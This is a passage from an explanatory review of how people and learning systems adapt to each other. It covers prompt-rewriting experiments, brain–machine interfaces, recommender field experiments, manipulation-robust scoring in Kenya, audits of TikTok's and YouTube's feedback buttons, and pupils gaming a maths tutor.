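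In a third group, the language model GPT-4 rewrote participants' prompts without their knowledge before DALL-E 3 received them. This rewriting removed 58% of the benefit of having the better model. Jahani and colleagues found that GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning. The rewriting also made the system harder to learn, because participants saw images that came from words they hadn't written.

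The experiment covered one upgrade and sessions of up to 25 minutes. No participant switched between models, so the experiment shows how people adapt to the model they are using, but not how long they keep old habits after an upgrade.

### Interfaces in which both sides learn

Researchers who build *brain–machine interfaces* have to deal with two learners, the user and the machine. The device records brain activity, and a program called a decoder turns it into movements, such as those of a cursor on a screen. The user learns which activity moves the cursor where, while the decoder may be adjusting how it interprets that activity. *Body–machine interfaces* work the same way with signals from the body, such as movements.

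If the user and the decoder both correct the same error, they can overshoot. Suppose the cursor lands 10 mm to the right of where the user aimed. If she corrects for half of the error and the decoder for the other half, the next attempt lands on target. It would also land on target if only one of them corrected for the whole error. But if both do, the cursor lands 10 mm to the left, then 10 mm to the right again, and so on.

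How often the decoder changes also affects whether users become skilled. According to the review *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, experiments have found that completely retraining the decoder every day disrupts learning, because the previous day's practice no longer applies. When the decoder was adjusted only occasionally, users showed signs of skill similar to those of people who kept a fixed decoder. The review also reports that in mathematical models, the combined system of user and decoder can become unstable if their learning rates don't suit each other. In the simulations in *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, however, a fairly broad range of learning rates for the interface worked well for a given user, and the user and interface settled faster than when only the user learned.

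How well users learn also depends on the interface. In the cursor-control and Lunar Lander experiments of *First Contact* (2022), people practised with one interface for ten rounds, then received another. They improved within each set of ten, but they learned more slowly and finished with worse results when the interfaces were chosen at random than when an algorithm was optimising them for the user. The algorithm changed the interface only between sets, so what users learned in one round still applied for the rest of the set.

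A decoder doesn't always need to adapt. *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Merel, Pianto and colleagues, 2015) proves that, under its assumptions, a user and a decoder that both learn can't do better than a user who learns to use an ideal fixed decoder perfectly. This is because the developer could have started with whatever decoder the adaptation produces. In practice, nobody knows that decoder in advance, few users learn perfectly, and recordings of brain activity drift over time.

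In many of these experiments, the researchers know what the user is trying to do, which a music service does not. If the task is to move a cursor to a target, they can measure every error. *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface* points out that common methods for adapting decoders depend on this knowledge and may not work where the user's goal is unclear. A recommender has to infer the goal from the same clicks it learns from.

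Robots that share a physical task with a person face a similar problem. The scoping review *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) lists a 2016 study by Nikolaidis et al. in which 69 people worked on a table-carrying task. The study was used to develop the Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model, in which the person and the robot adapt to each other. This matters because a robot that always gives way will mistake a person's first habit for a firm preference. The person might gladly have switched to a better route if the robot had tried one, but the robot would have no data on that.

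### Judgements that drift towards the AI's

People can also take on a system's errors without wishing to influence it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked 50 people to judge whether groups of 12 faces, each group shown for half a second, were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but the participants said "more sad" 53% of the time. This small bias was present at the start and mostly disappeared after the first quarter of the session.

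Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it classified groups as "more sad" 65% of the time. The bias grew because the answers were noisy. When the researchers trained the program on correct answers with the same 3-point bias towards sadness, its bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with that bias, it classified every group as more sad. A program that finds no other pattern can still match slightly more than half of its training answers by always giving the more common one.

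Another 50 people did the task alone and then with the program. On each trial with the program, they answered, saw the program's answer, and could then change theirs. The table shows how often their first answer was "more sad".

| | Share of "more sad" answers |
|---|---|
| Alone | 49.9% |
| With the program, first block of trials | 50.7% |
| With the program, last block of trials | 61.4% |

The same people gave both sets of answers and the program stayed fixed, so neither a changed mix of users nor a changed system can explain the rise. People who saw answers from other people instead did not become more biased. Bias grew less when Glickman and Sharot presented the program's answers as a person's than when participants knew the answers came from an AI. The rise therefore depended partly on who or what participants thought had given the answers, as well as on the answers themselves.

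If these participants had gone on to label faces for the next version of the program, their labels would have been more biased than those that trained the first one. A developer who compared the program's answers with its users' opinions would probably have seen agreement improve at the same time. Glickman and Sharot didn't train a new version on participants' labels, so the experiment doesn't show how far the bias would grow over several rounds of training. Accurate programs, by contrast, improved people's judgements.

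Such drift is harder to correct than steering. A listener who presses "like" on a song she dislikes still knows she dislikes it, and might say so in a confidential survey. The people in this experiment were often unaware of how much the program had influenced them, so they would have given the same biased answer if asked for their honest opinion. Glickman and Sharot could detect the bias only because they knew how many of the groups were sad.

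### Few studies let both sides change

Most research on people and AI doesn't run long enough to observe these loops, or doesn't let both sides adapt. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) reviewed 50 works in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* and found that the person and the AI both adapted in only 7 of them. In 23 neither did, and only 11 works observed people for more than one episode. Moghaddam and Alipour selected works to cover as many mechanisms as possible, so these numbers don't measure how common such studies are in the field. But they were looking for adaptive systems, and in most of the works they selected, at least one side still didn't adapt.

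Kumar and colleagues appear to report the opposite, with two-way adaptation in 84% of the papers they assessed, but they had searched specifically for papers on mutual learning and adaptation, so the percentage is little evidence of how rare such papers are. They also found that researchers use terms such as "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably, which makes it hard to tell from a title whether both the people and the machine changed. Several of the experiments in their table had fewer than 20 participants.

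The experiments that reveal most about users often use a machine that doesn't learn from them. The virtual dog followed a script, and the image generators and the face-judging program stayed the same while people used them. This makes the results easier to interpret, because any change must come from the people, but it means that people and machine can't keep adapting to each other. They could in the three card and shape games, which were expensive for academic research. Chen and colleagues spent $11,180 on 7,230 games over four weeks, and Suhr and Artzi spent nearly $16,000 on 3,368 games.

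## Field experiments on live platforms and with real incentives

Companies can run much larger experiments than universities because they already have the users. They usually run an *A/B test*, in which they randomly assign users to the current product (group A) or a changed one (group B) and compare what the two groups do over a few days or weeks. Companies test page layouts, recommendation algorithms and new chatbot versions this way. As in the laboratory experiments, random assignment means that a clear difference between the groups comes from the change.

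A short test shows how people react before they get used to a change. If a music service adds a button, many listeners will press it in the first week just to see what it does, so the test will overstate later use. This is a *novelty effect*. Other reactions develop only after the test has ended. Listeners may need a month to learn how to use the button well, or that it isn't worth pressing.

### How Google measured what users had learned

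A longer test gives people time to adapt, but it doesn't show how much of the difference between the groups comes from adaptation. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe this problem at Google, where they wanted to know whether people were learning to ignore the advertisements on search pages. A change such as showing more ads has a large direct effect on clicks, and this effect varies with the season and with other updates to the page. The learned effect is often much smaller, so these variations can hide it. The researchers found it practically impossible to correct for them with statistical models, and changed the design of the experiment instead:

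1. Before the test, both groups see the same pages. If they already click differently, something is wrong with the random assignment.
2. During the test, which can last several months, group A sees the old pages and group B sees the new ones.
3. Afterwards, in the *post-period*, both groups see the same pages again. Any difference that remains must come from what they experienced during the test.

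In an invented example, group A sees two ads per page during the test and group B sees four.

| Clicks on ads per 100 searches | Group A | Group B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test (both see two ads) | 6.0 | 6.0 | no difference |
| First week of the test | 6.0 | 8.0 | +33% |
| Last week of the test, before Christmas | 7.5 | 9.0 | +20% |
| Post-period (both see two ads) | 6.0 | 5.4 | −10% |

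The company can't tell from the test alone whether group B's lead shrank because people grew tired of the ads or because Christmas shoppers click differently. In the post-period, when everyone sees identical pages, the people who had seen four ads click 10% less than the others. That difference accounts for the whole decline in group B's lead, from 33% to 20%, since 1.33 × 0.9 ≈ 1.2.

A post-period gives no result until the test is over, so Hohnhold and colleagues added a daily comparison. Each day they took a fresh random sample of users who normally saw the old pages and showed them the new ones for that day only. These newcomers and group B saw the same pages on the same day, but only group B had long experience of them. In the example, the newcomers would click 10 times per 100 searches in the last week and group B 9 times, which again gives a learned effect of −10%.

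The researchers followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads with this method. In each case, people's willingness to click levelled off over time, roughly along an exponential curve:

learned effect after time *t* = *L* × (1 − e^(−*kt*)).

*L* is the eventual effect and *k* is the rate of learning, which was about the same for all ten changes. If people in the example do half their learning during the three-month test, the learned effect will eventually reach −20% and group B's lead will fall to 7%, whereas a one-week test would have shown a lead of 33%.

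*Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the conference paper behind the method, reports that people's readiness to click on any ad depended on how relevant the ads they had already seen or clicked were, and on the quality of the pages those ads led to. The researchers call a fall in this readiness *ads blindness* and a rise *ads sightedness*. Partly because of these studies, Google gave more weight to users' satisfaction in its ad auction in 2011. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

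Because of ads blindness, people who have seen bad ads click less often on good ones, so the click rates a system learns from partly reflect earlier ads. This breaks the exogeneity assumption, even though users have only learned what to expect and aren't trying to steer the system.

The method has some limits. Google identified people by cookies, small files in a browser that users can delete, so the results may apply only to people who keep their cookies for months. Hohnhold and colleagues think this is unlikely, because it wouldn't explain why the quality of the ads predicts the effect. They also had few data points for their predictions, because each one took a study of about three months. They found changes to the look of the page much harder to predict than changes to the ads.

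This work is now more than a decade old and describes the search pages of its time. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, designed experiments to study how members' behaviour changes over time with the number of ads in their feeds. Facebook keeps a holdout group of users who get none of the changes it is testing, to measure the combined effect of many changes over the years. Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used this group for a nine-year experiment on advertising, because users can take a while to adjust. A holdout group measures the total long-run effect of a change, but without a post-period it doesn't separate the effect of user learning from the direct effect of the change.

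Post-periods are also harder to interpret on services that build a profile of each user. If a video service puts both groups back on the same algorithm, their feeds will still differ because the algorithm has learned different things about them. The remaining gap between the groups may then come from these profiles as well as from what the users have learned.

### A sleep reminder that kept people up

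*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment with this difficulty. It ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. The platform wanted to reduce late-night viewing, so 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers, in a friendly tone, that it was time to go to sleep.

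The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to receive the campaign. Its recommender normally gives each video a score based on the user, the video and the context, and shows the videos with the highest scores. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a bonus *b* to the reminders for these users:

score = *f*(user, video, context) + *b*.

The bonus stopped once a user had received one reminder. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the campaign group with 100,000 from the control group, who had the normal ranking throughout. About 18% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group.

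Contrary to the platform's intention, late-night use during the campaign week was 14.75% higher in the campaign group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. These averages include the large majority who never received a reminder. If the whole effect came from people who received one because of the bonus, their late-night use rose by about 93% and their total use by 13.5%. After the bonus ended, late-night use stayed between 3.6% and 6.9% higher for eight weeks, and total use stayed 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks before the difference faded.

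Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign retrained the recommender. In their account, the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos, so it rarely showed them any and got too little evidence to correct the mistake. The bonus pushed a celebrity video into these users' feeds, their response provided that evidence, and the recommender went on to choose similar material after the bonus ended. They call this *forced exploration*.

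If they are right, the later feedback shifted because the system adapted to tastes its users already had, without the users adapting to it. Viewers didn't have to learn or believe anything about the algorithm, and they may have responded honestly to every video.

The main evidence for this account is a lasting change in the feeds. In the campaign group, the share of recommended videos about games rose by 3.9% relative to the control group, and the share about books fell by 2.4%. Both differences persisted over the following eight weeks. In general, a type of video gained more if it had been common in celebrity fans' feeds before the experiment (p < 0.001).

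This pattern is also some evidence against a rival explanation, that the reminders worked as advertisements for celebrities. Advertising should have made people more willing to watch celebrity-related videos in particular when the recommender offered them, but they watched a larger share of what it offered in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrities (p = 0.23). Luo and colleagues attribute this to better recommendations within each category. They can't fully rule out that the reminders made people fonder of the whole platform, but they point out that viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't select, did not change.

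Other parts of the evidence are weaker. Luo and colleagues expected the largest changes among users whose feeds had contained a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the recommender had the most left to learn about them. The share of celebrity videos did rise most in those groups, by 1.1% and 1.7%, but the differences from the group with the most celebrity content were not statistically significant. Celebrity videos also gained less than games, which is odd if the recommender had mainly learned that users liked celebrities. The share of celebrity videos rose by 1.5% during the campaign and by only 0.6% afterwards.

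The late nights could be partly a cause of the change in the feeds instead of a result. The recommender takes the time of day into account, so someone who watches more at 2 a.m. will get more of the videos it picks for that hour, which may well include games. Luo and colleagues reject habit as an explanation because habit would repeat old viewing patterns without reshaping the feed. But a habit of staying up later could reshape the feed if the recommender picks different videos at night. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would help test this.

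A stronger test would repeat the campaign but have the recommender ignore the resulting data for a random half of the users who received it. If late-night use stayed high in that half too, the users themselves must have changed. The campaign is worth repeating anyway, because a near doubling of late-night use is a remarkable effect for one short video on a service that shows the average user about 400 a day.

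Luo and colleagues describe the new recommendations as a better match for people's tastes, but they judge this by viewing behavior and leave open whether users were better off. A viewer who had meant to go to sleep may keep watching and still wish the recommendations had not been offered.

### Paying people according to their phone use

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured how hard it is for people to distort a signal on purpose, which the Google and short-video experiments don't show. Their experiment tested strategic classification with real people and real money in Kenya, where lenders use phone data to decide who gets a loan. Borrowers there have good reason to game the data. In one case, a man used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

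The researchers couldn't legally make loans, so they built an app that paid people according to how they used their phones, and 1,557 people in Nairobi took part. The app recorded over 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. In some weeks, participants' pay didn't depend on their phone use, so the researchers could observe their natural behaviour. In other weeks, the app added, or sometimes deducted, a randomly chosen amount for a single behaviour, such as adding 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each call they received.

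To turn the responses into costs, Björkegren and colleagues assumed that each further step away from natural behaviour is harder than the last. If *x*₀ is someone's natural level of a behaviour and *x* is the level the app observes, the cost of the change is

½*c*(*x* − *x*₀)².

A person who earns β per unit does best to continue until the cost of one more unit equals β, which happens when *x* − *x*₀ = β/*c*. The researchers could therefore work out *c* from how strongly people reacted to random payments. The last column of the table applies the formula to a payment of 1 cent per unit.

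| Behaviour | Estimated *c* | Predicted weekly increase |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Number of people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |

People responded roughly in proportion to the payment, as the formula implies, but less strongly to deductions. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

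These differences cause most of the trouble for a decision rule, because it can't correct for them by subtracting the same amount from everyone. Let *y* be the payment that a person ought to get, and let the rule pay α + β*x*. An ordinary rule chooses α and β to minimise the average of

(*y* − α − β*x*₀)²,

as though people would go on behaving naturally. The robust rule allows for their reaction and minimises the average of

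(*y* − α − β(*x*₀ + β/*c*))².

In an invented example, suppose that the right payment equals a person's natural level of some behaviour, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half of the people can't change the behaviour, and the other half raise it by 2 units for each unit of pay. The ordinary rule pays 1 per unit of behaviour. It pays the first half correctly and overpays the second half by 2, so its mean squared error is 2. The robust rule pays 0.59 per unit and subtracts 0.35 from each person's payment. It is less accurate for the first half but gives the second half less reason to inflate their behaviour, and its mean squared error is 0.29.

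In the last stage of the experiment, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, for example, high earners. The researchers knew the right answers, mostly from an initial survey. They randomly varied which rule the app used and whether it showed participants the formula. For income, the ordinary rule rewarded calls made and texts received, and deducted money for texts sent. The robust rule kept most of the reward for calls but cut the deduction for sent texts by nearly three quarters. It also replaced received texts with evening texts, which are harder to manipulate.

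The next table gives the typical error in the payments (the root mean squared error) across all the characteristics the app tried to guess.

| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When the formula was hidden, the ordinary and robust rules performed about equally well. People knew what the app was trying to guess, but they changed their behaviour in the direction the rule rewarded in only 39% of the researchers' comparisons. When they could see the formula, this rose to 75%, and the ordinary rule's error grew by 23%. The robust rule's error when disclosed was only 9.3% higher than the ordinary rule's when hidden, and 11% higher than its own when hidden. An earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), put the robust rule's increase at about 8%.

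Many companies deal with gaming by keeping their rules secret and retraining them regularly. Björkegren and colleagues simulated retraining but did not test it in the experiment. The retrained rule kept switching between relying heavily on an easily inflated behaviour and ignoring it, and after about 1,000 rounds its squared error was still at least 160 times that of the robust rule. They chose the simulation's numbers to illustrate a case in which manipulation does a lot of damage, so this ratio is weak evidence about real lenders.

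The experiment may also make the robust rule look better than it is. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain that they preferred to test characteristics for which the two rules differed enough, and that these may be unusually sensitive to manipulation. Each rule also used at most three behaviours, so that people could read it on a small screen. Even without gaming, phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income.

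### Could a platform measure such costs for likes?

A music service wanting to discount likes in the same way would first need to know how people use the button when they have nothing to gain from it. The experiment in Kenya included weeks without incentives to measure this. Most music listeners already believe that likes affect their recommendations, and as Treiman and colleagues found with the ultimatum game, people may keep their new habits after the incentive is gone. Björkegren and colleagues describe a version of their method for behaviour that people are already gaming. It estimates natural behaviour and costs together, but it still needs random changes to the rule, and its results depend more on the model's assumptions.

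Asking people how easily they could change a behaviour would be cheaper than running an experiment, but their answers may not be precise enough. Björkegren and colleagues asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. These predictions implied that, of seven behaviours, the hardest to change was about one and a half times as hard to change as the easiest. In the experiment, the ratio was about 100. Even so, the researchers' model predicted that a rule based on the survey would predict income better than the ordinary rule if both were public, though it would predict intelligence no better.

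Another difficulty is that the app paid in cents, while a listener who steers her recommendations gets better songs, and nobody knows how much she values them. A service could still compare signals with each other by telling random groups of listeners that different signals count for more, making that true, and measuring which signals change. The music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues took the first of these steps, and its results suggest that ratings are easier to distort than listening times.

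However, the model used in Kenya assumes that everybody wants a higher payment, so people's distortions have a predictable direction. Listeners who steer may withhold a like from a song they enjoy or give one to a song they don't. If the two kinds of distortion cancel out, as in the invented music service with its 165 likes, the estimate of *c* would make likes look impossible to manipulate.

The service could notice the problem only if it knew which songs people enjoyed, just as the researchers in Kenya knew who had a high income. It could ask a random sample of listeners and promise not to share their answers with the recommender. This would show how far likes have diverged from enjoyment, but the service would still have to decide what it wants the like button to measure. A listener who clicks "like" on a mediocre punk song because she wants more punk gives the service useful information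 about what to play next. If the service discounted her like as a distortion, it would play her less of the punk she asked for.

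## What users report doing, and whether platform controls respond

A platform's logs record which button a listener pressed but not why. After their music-player experiment, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to or "hide" things from the algorithms on the services they normally use. Participants described a wide range of habits, which distort the platform's data in different ways.

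| What people said they do | What the platform records |
|---|---|
| Withhold a like from a song they enjoy, to avoid a feed full of similar artists | No like, as if the song had left them cold |
| Like a mediocre song by an artist they love | A like without much enjoyment |
| Leave a playlist of one genre running for a day or two | Many hours of listening, perhaps to an empty room |
| Use private browsing to look something up | Nothing linked to their account |
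| Keep separate accounts for different moods | Several users with narrower tastes than the real one |

Private browsing leaves the remaining data accurate but incomplete, which can still skew recommendations if the system treats missing data as evidence. The television recommender of Hu and colleagues would count a show that someone watched only in private mode as a weak dislike.

One participant went much further to stay unpredictable and get new material on YouTube. This person clicked "like" on videos they disliked and "dislike" on videos they liked, so the platform would learn more about them by ignoring these ratings. They also left the room while unwanted videos played, then watched what they really wanted from their list of subscriptions.

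### How many people say they steer

Cen and colleagues report that about 47% of participants definitely steer their own services. An answer counted as steering only if it showed that the person anticipated the effect on later recommendations and changed their behaviour because of it. The researchers had ChatGPT sort the answers in ten separate sessions and averaged the results. The share had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across sessions, so a single session could easily have put it at 30% or 65%. In an earlier draft, the researchers sorted the answers by hand and found that only about 20% definitely steered, 42% did not and 38% were unclear. Many of the unclear cases were people who knew about the algorithm but might have been liking things only because they enjoyed them.

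The draft's abstract also says that 60% of participants reported "strategizing". This figure describes behaviour in the experiment, not everyday life, and covers only the participants who expected recommendations. Of these, 60% said they had changed their behaviour between listening sessions, compared with 41% of the others. The later version of the paper finds no such gap, which makes more sense, because participants were promised recommendations before the first session, and those who steered from the start had nothing to change. Some participants who received neither the promise nor any information about the algorithm also reported a change, perhaps because they had got used to the player.

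*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a second survey and compares people's answers with those of language models set up to imitate them. Hannah Li worked on both this study and the music-player experiment. The table shows the people's answers.

| | TikTok (234 people) | Netflix (392 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Believe the service learns from past interactions | 90% | 93% |
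| Give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to get more or less of something | 53% | 54% |
| Scroll faster past unwanted content, or change how they treat other content | 51% | 31% |
| Watch, listen to or like things they don't much like, to be polite or support a creator | 11% | 7% |

The second row is weak evidence of how many likes are false. Someone who gives a film she enjoyed a thumbs-up to get more like it is trying to influence Netflix, but she is also rating the film accurately. The behavior in the last row is closer to misreporting, because the question was about content that people didn't particularly like.

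The answers generated by language models exaggerated all of this. For Netflix, 99.5% of the generated answers indicated using the thumbs to influence recommendations, compared with 54% of the answers from the people being imitated. A company that tested a new feedback button on simulated users like these could badly overestimate how many of its customers try to influence their recommendations.

### How far to trust the answers

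The question that produced the 47% was leading because it gave two examples of steering, giving a thumbs-up to get similar songs and avoiding an advertisement, before asking people how and why they did such things. Someone who had done either once, years ago, could truthfully say yes. Others may have claimed a habit to look clever or careful about their privacy.

A "do you ever" question also doesn't measure how often users steer. If 47% of users steer and they give likes as often as everyone else, steering affects about 2.4% of all likes when they steer with one like in 20, and nearly a quarter when they steer with every second like.

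People can also underreport steering, as some participants in the music-player experiment may have done. A listener who has skipped her guilty pleasures for years may no longer notice that she does it. Asking people about a small random sample of their clicks, right as they make them, would reduce recall problems, but it would also remind them that someone is watching what they click.

The surveys are therefore good evidence that users steer learning systems outside the laboratory, and of how they do it, but a poor measure of how common this is.

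### Wrong theories still change the data

Users rarely know how a recommender works, so they rely on *folk theories*. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes these as explanations that circulate among users and that they believe to be true. One of Cen's participants avoided linking accounts with friends, believing that algorithms treat friends as having similar tastes. Another would search for a product on Google to get advertisements for it.

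Such a theory affects the data whether or not it is correct, as with the skipped cat video. Suppose 600 out of 1,000 viewers enjoy a cooking video and would normally watch it to the end. If 150 of them leave early because they believe that watching longer will fill their feeds with cooking videos, the share who finish falls from 60% to 45%. Even if the platform ignores viewing time for now, these misleading early exits stay in the logs, and the platform may later train a new model on them.

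Some TikTok users have reported that the "Not Interested" button failed to stop unwanted videos. Kaplan and colleagues cite such reports from qualitative studies by DeVito (2022), on transfeminine creators, and by Harris and co-authors (2023), on Black creators, and set out to test whether the button works.

### An audit of TikTok's "Not Interested" button

The researchers used automated accounts on emulated phones. To compare different reactions fairly, they needed several accounts with identical histories, so they recorded the data one account sent to TikTok and replayed it from new accounts. In a check, the new accounts received about as many cooking videos as the original did.

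In the first phase, an account searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results, and then went through 200 videos in its main feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. When the topic was cooking, 89 of the 200 videos were about it, compared with 17 for an account that skipped everything. For sports betting the numbers were 89 and 3, and for fitness 76 and 3.

Copies of the account then received another 200 videos each. Some copies skipped every video, while others watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not Interested". In a preliminary test with cooking, the researchers also let some copies keep watching as before.

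| Reaction to cooking videos | Share of cooking videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching | 30.5% |
| Skipped | 16% |
| Marked "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The button cut cooking videos by 84%, to about the level of an account with no history of watching them, even though the account had watched each video before pressing it. The comparison probably understates how well skipping works, because the skipping accounts skipped everything, so TikTok couldn't tell that they disliked cooking in particular. A person who skips cooking videos but watches football sends a clearer signal.

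The full experiment had a third phase of 200 videos, in which some accounts went back to watching videos on the topic while their twins continued to skip or mark them. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" if the account that went back then received significantly more videos on the topic than its twin. They ran the experiment five times for each topic.

| | Button reduced the topic more than skipping did | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after "Not Interested" |
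|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?*, an article from the researchers' university, reports that unwanted topics may return within minutes once users stop pressing the "Not Interested" button. The experiment doesn't quite support this, because the accounts where the topic returned had also started watching every video on it again. To test whether the button's effect wears off, the researchers would have needed accounts that stopped pressing it but didn't go back to watching those videos.

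When a feed resumes showing content that a user had asked not to see, whether this relapse is a fault depends on why she is watching it again. If she has changed her mind, the feed is right to show it. But she may be trying to avoid gambling and have given in to an impulse. She would then want her earlier instruction to hold, as the considered self would in the potato-chip model. The recommender receives the same viewing record in both cases.

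Kaplan and colleagues stress that the results are also compatible with users' complaints. If 4.75% of videos are still about cooking, and each is an independent draw, a user has a 91% chance of seeing at least one in the next 50. She may well conclude that the button is broken, although it has removed five out of every six cooking videos.

An audit like this one can go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits after three years and found that the situation had changed significantly. The data TikTok held on the test accounts suggested that the recommender may ignore explicit actions in some audit set-ups. Small differences in how the accounts behaved also affected the results.

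### YouTube's buttons in 2022

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), an older study by the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, used data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension. According to Screen Rant, the data ran from December 2021 to June 2022 and covered over half a billion recommended videos. Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds* reports that YouTube's "dislike" button prevented 12% of unwanted recommendations and "not interested" prevented 11%. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%.

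These figures are far below the 84% in the TikTok test, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. They cover different platforms several years apart, and the TikTok accounts marked every video that the researchers' software recognised as on topic, which few people would have the patience to do.

YouTube objected that the researchers had misunderstood the buttons. TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want* reports a spokesperson's reply that they apply to a particular video or channel, not to a whole topic. If so, many users misunderstood them too. Someone who presses "not interested" on 20 diet videos because she wants no more of them believes she has repeated one request 20 times, but YouTube receives 20 separate complaints, some about channels whose videos on other subjects she wouldn't mind.

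### What happens to a button that seems broken

Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 participants about how much control they felt they had. India TV (2022) quotes the report as saying that many "take a trial-and-error approach to controlling their recommendations, with limited success". Trial and error changes what a press of the button means, because some people stop using the controls while others use them more.

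Suppose 500 of a service's 1,000 viewers don't want videos on some topic. In the first month, 200 of them press "not interested" once each. The videos keep coming, so in the second month 100 of those 200 give up and the other 100 press it three times each.

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers who press the button | 200 | 100 |
| Presses | 200 | 300 |
| Share of silent viewers who don't want the topic | 38% | 44% |

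Although nobody's taste had changed, a platform that counts presses would infer that dislike of the topic had grown by half, while one that counts people would infer that it had halved. The 300 viewers who never pressed the button, perhaps because they didn't know about it, were a source of initial bias. On TikTok, users have to open the share menu or hold a finger on the video to find the button.

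Presses would also fall if the platform fixed the button, since viewers would then see fewer unwanted videos. To distinguish this from resignation, the platform could make the button stronger for a random half of its users and show both halves the same few test videos from topics they had rejected before. If the half with the stronger button pressed it more often on these videos, some of the earlier silence was resignation. Neither audit shows how common resignation is. Kaplan and colleagues used automated accounts, which can't get discouraged, and the volunteers' reports of trial and error don't show how their use of the buttons changed over time.

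### Letting users say what they want

Users who like things to steer their recommendations are making a request indirectly. A direct way to make it would leave the like button free to record enjoyment. TikTok offers keyword filters and a way to refresh the feed. Spotify lets listeners exclude a playlist, such as sleep music, from their taste profile, so they don't have to play music they don't want to hear to offset it.

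Demand for such controls seems moderate. When Peng and colleagues asked people which controls they would like over recommendations, respondents chose about two from a menu on average, for both TikTok and Netflix. Cen and colleagues suggest that methods that involve users more directly could improve cooperation between users and the algorithm, but leave testing these methods to future work.

A test of the new control would have to compare people's likes with what they enjoyed, not just measure whether they use the control or like their feeds better. A service could give a random half of its listeners a box for typing requests, then privately ask a sample from both halves which songs they had enjoyed. If likes matched enjoyment more closely among listeners with the box, the box would have reduced steering. The effect might take months to appear if old habits persist, as they do in the ultimatum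 game.

People could also exaggerate what they type in the text box. Someone who wants slightly less cooking might type "no cooking at all" if she expects the service to comply only partly, just as a rater exaggerates to outweigh the others. She has less reason to exaggerate if the control responds predictably and she can see what it did. If the box seems to do nothing, she would go back to using the like button to influence what she is shown.

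## Usage records from tutoring software, rating systems and AI assistants

Unlike surveys, usage records don't depend on people remembering or admitting what they did, and they can cover years of ordinary use. But people aren't randomly assigned to be long-standing users or newcomers, so a difference between the two groups doesn't prove that anyone adapted. The difference may reflect *survivorship*, where people who got little out of a service left, so those who stayed look more capable even though none of them has changed. It may also reflect a *cohort difference*, where people who joined early were different from the start. For example, a chatbot's early users may include more programmers. Long-standing users may also bring different tasks.

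### Pupils who game a maths tutor

For *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), Baker, Corbett and colleagues watched 70 American pupils, aged about 12 to 14, use a program that taught them to draw scatterplots. Some pupils repeatedly asked for help until the program gave them the answer. Others typed 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until it accepted a number. The researchers call this "gaming the system" and distinguish it from cheating because the pupils exploited loopholes without breaking a rule.

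Two observers recorded what each pupil was doing in about eight 20-second slots, watching from the corner of an eye so that pupils wouldn't notice. They saw 24% of the pupils gaming the software at least once, although gaming took up only about 3% of the time. The true share of pupils who gamed is probably higher, because a pupil who games 10% of the time has a 43% chance of not doing it in any of eight randomly timed slots.

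Pupils who gamed the system more did worse on the test after the lesson (r = −0.38). Chatting, staring into space and reading magazines had weaker links with the test score, none of them statistically significant, so lost time alone is unlikely to explain the lower scores. The finding was partly luck. According to the later retrospective *Gaming the System*, the study was originally about off-task behaviour and would not have included gaming if it had been designed to test a single hypothesis.

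| | Pupils | Score before the lesson | Score after the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
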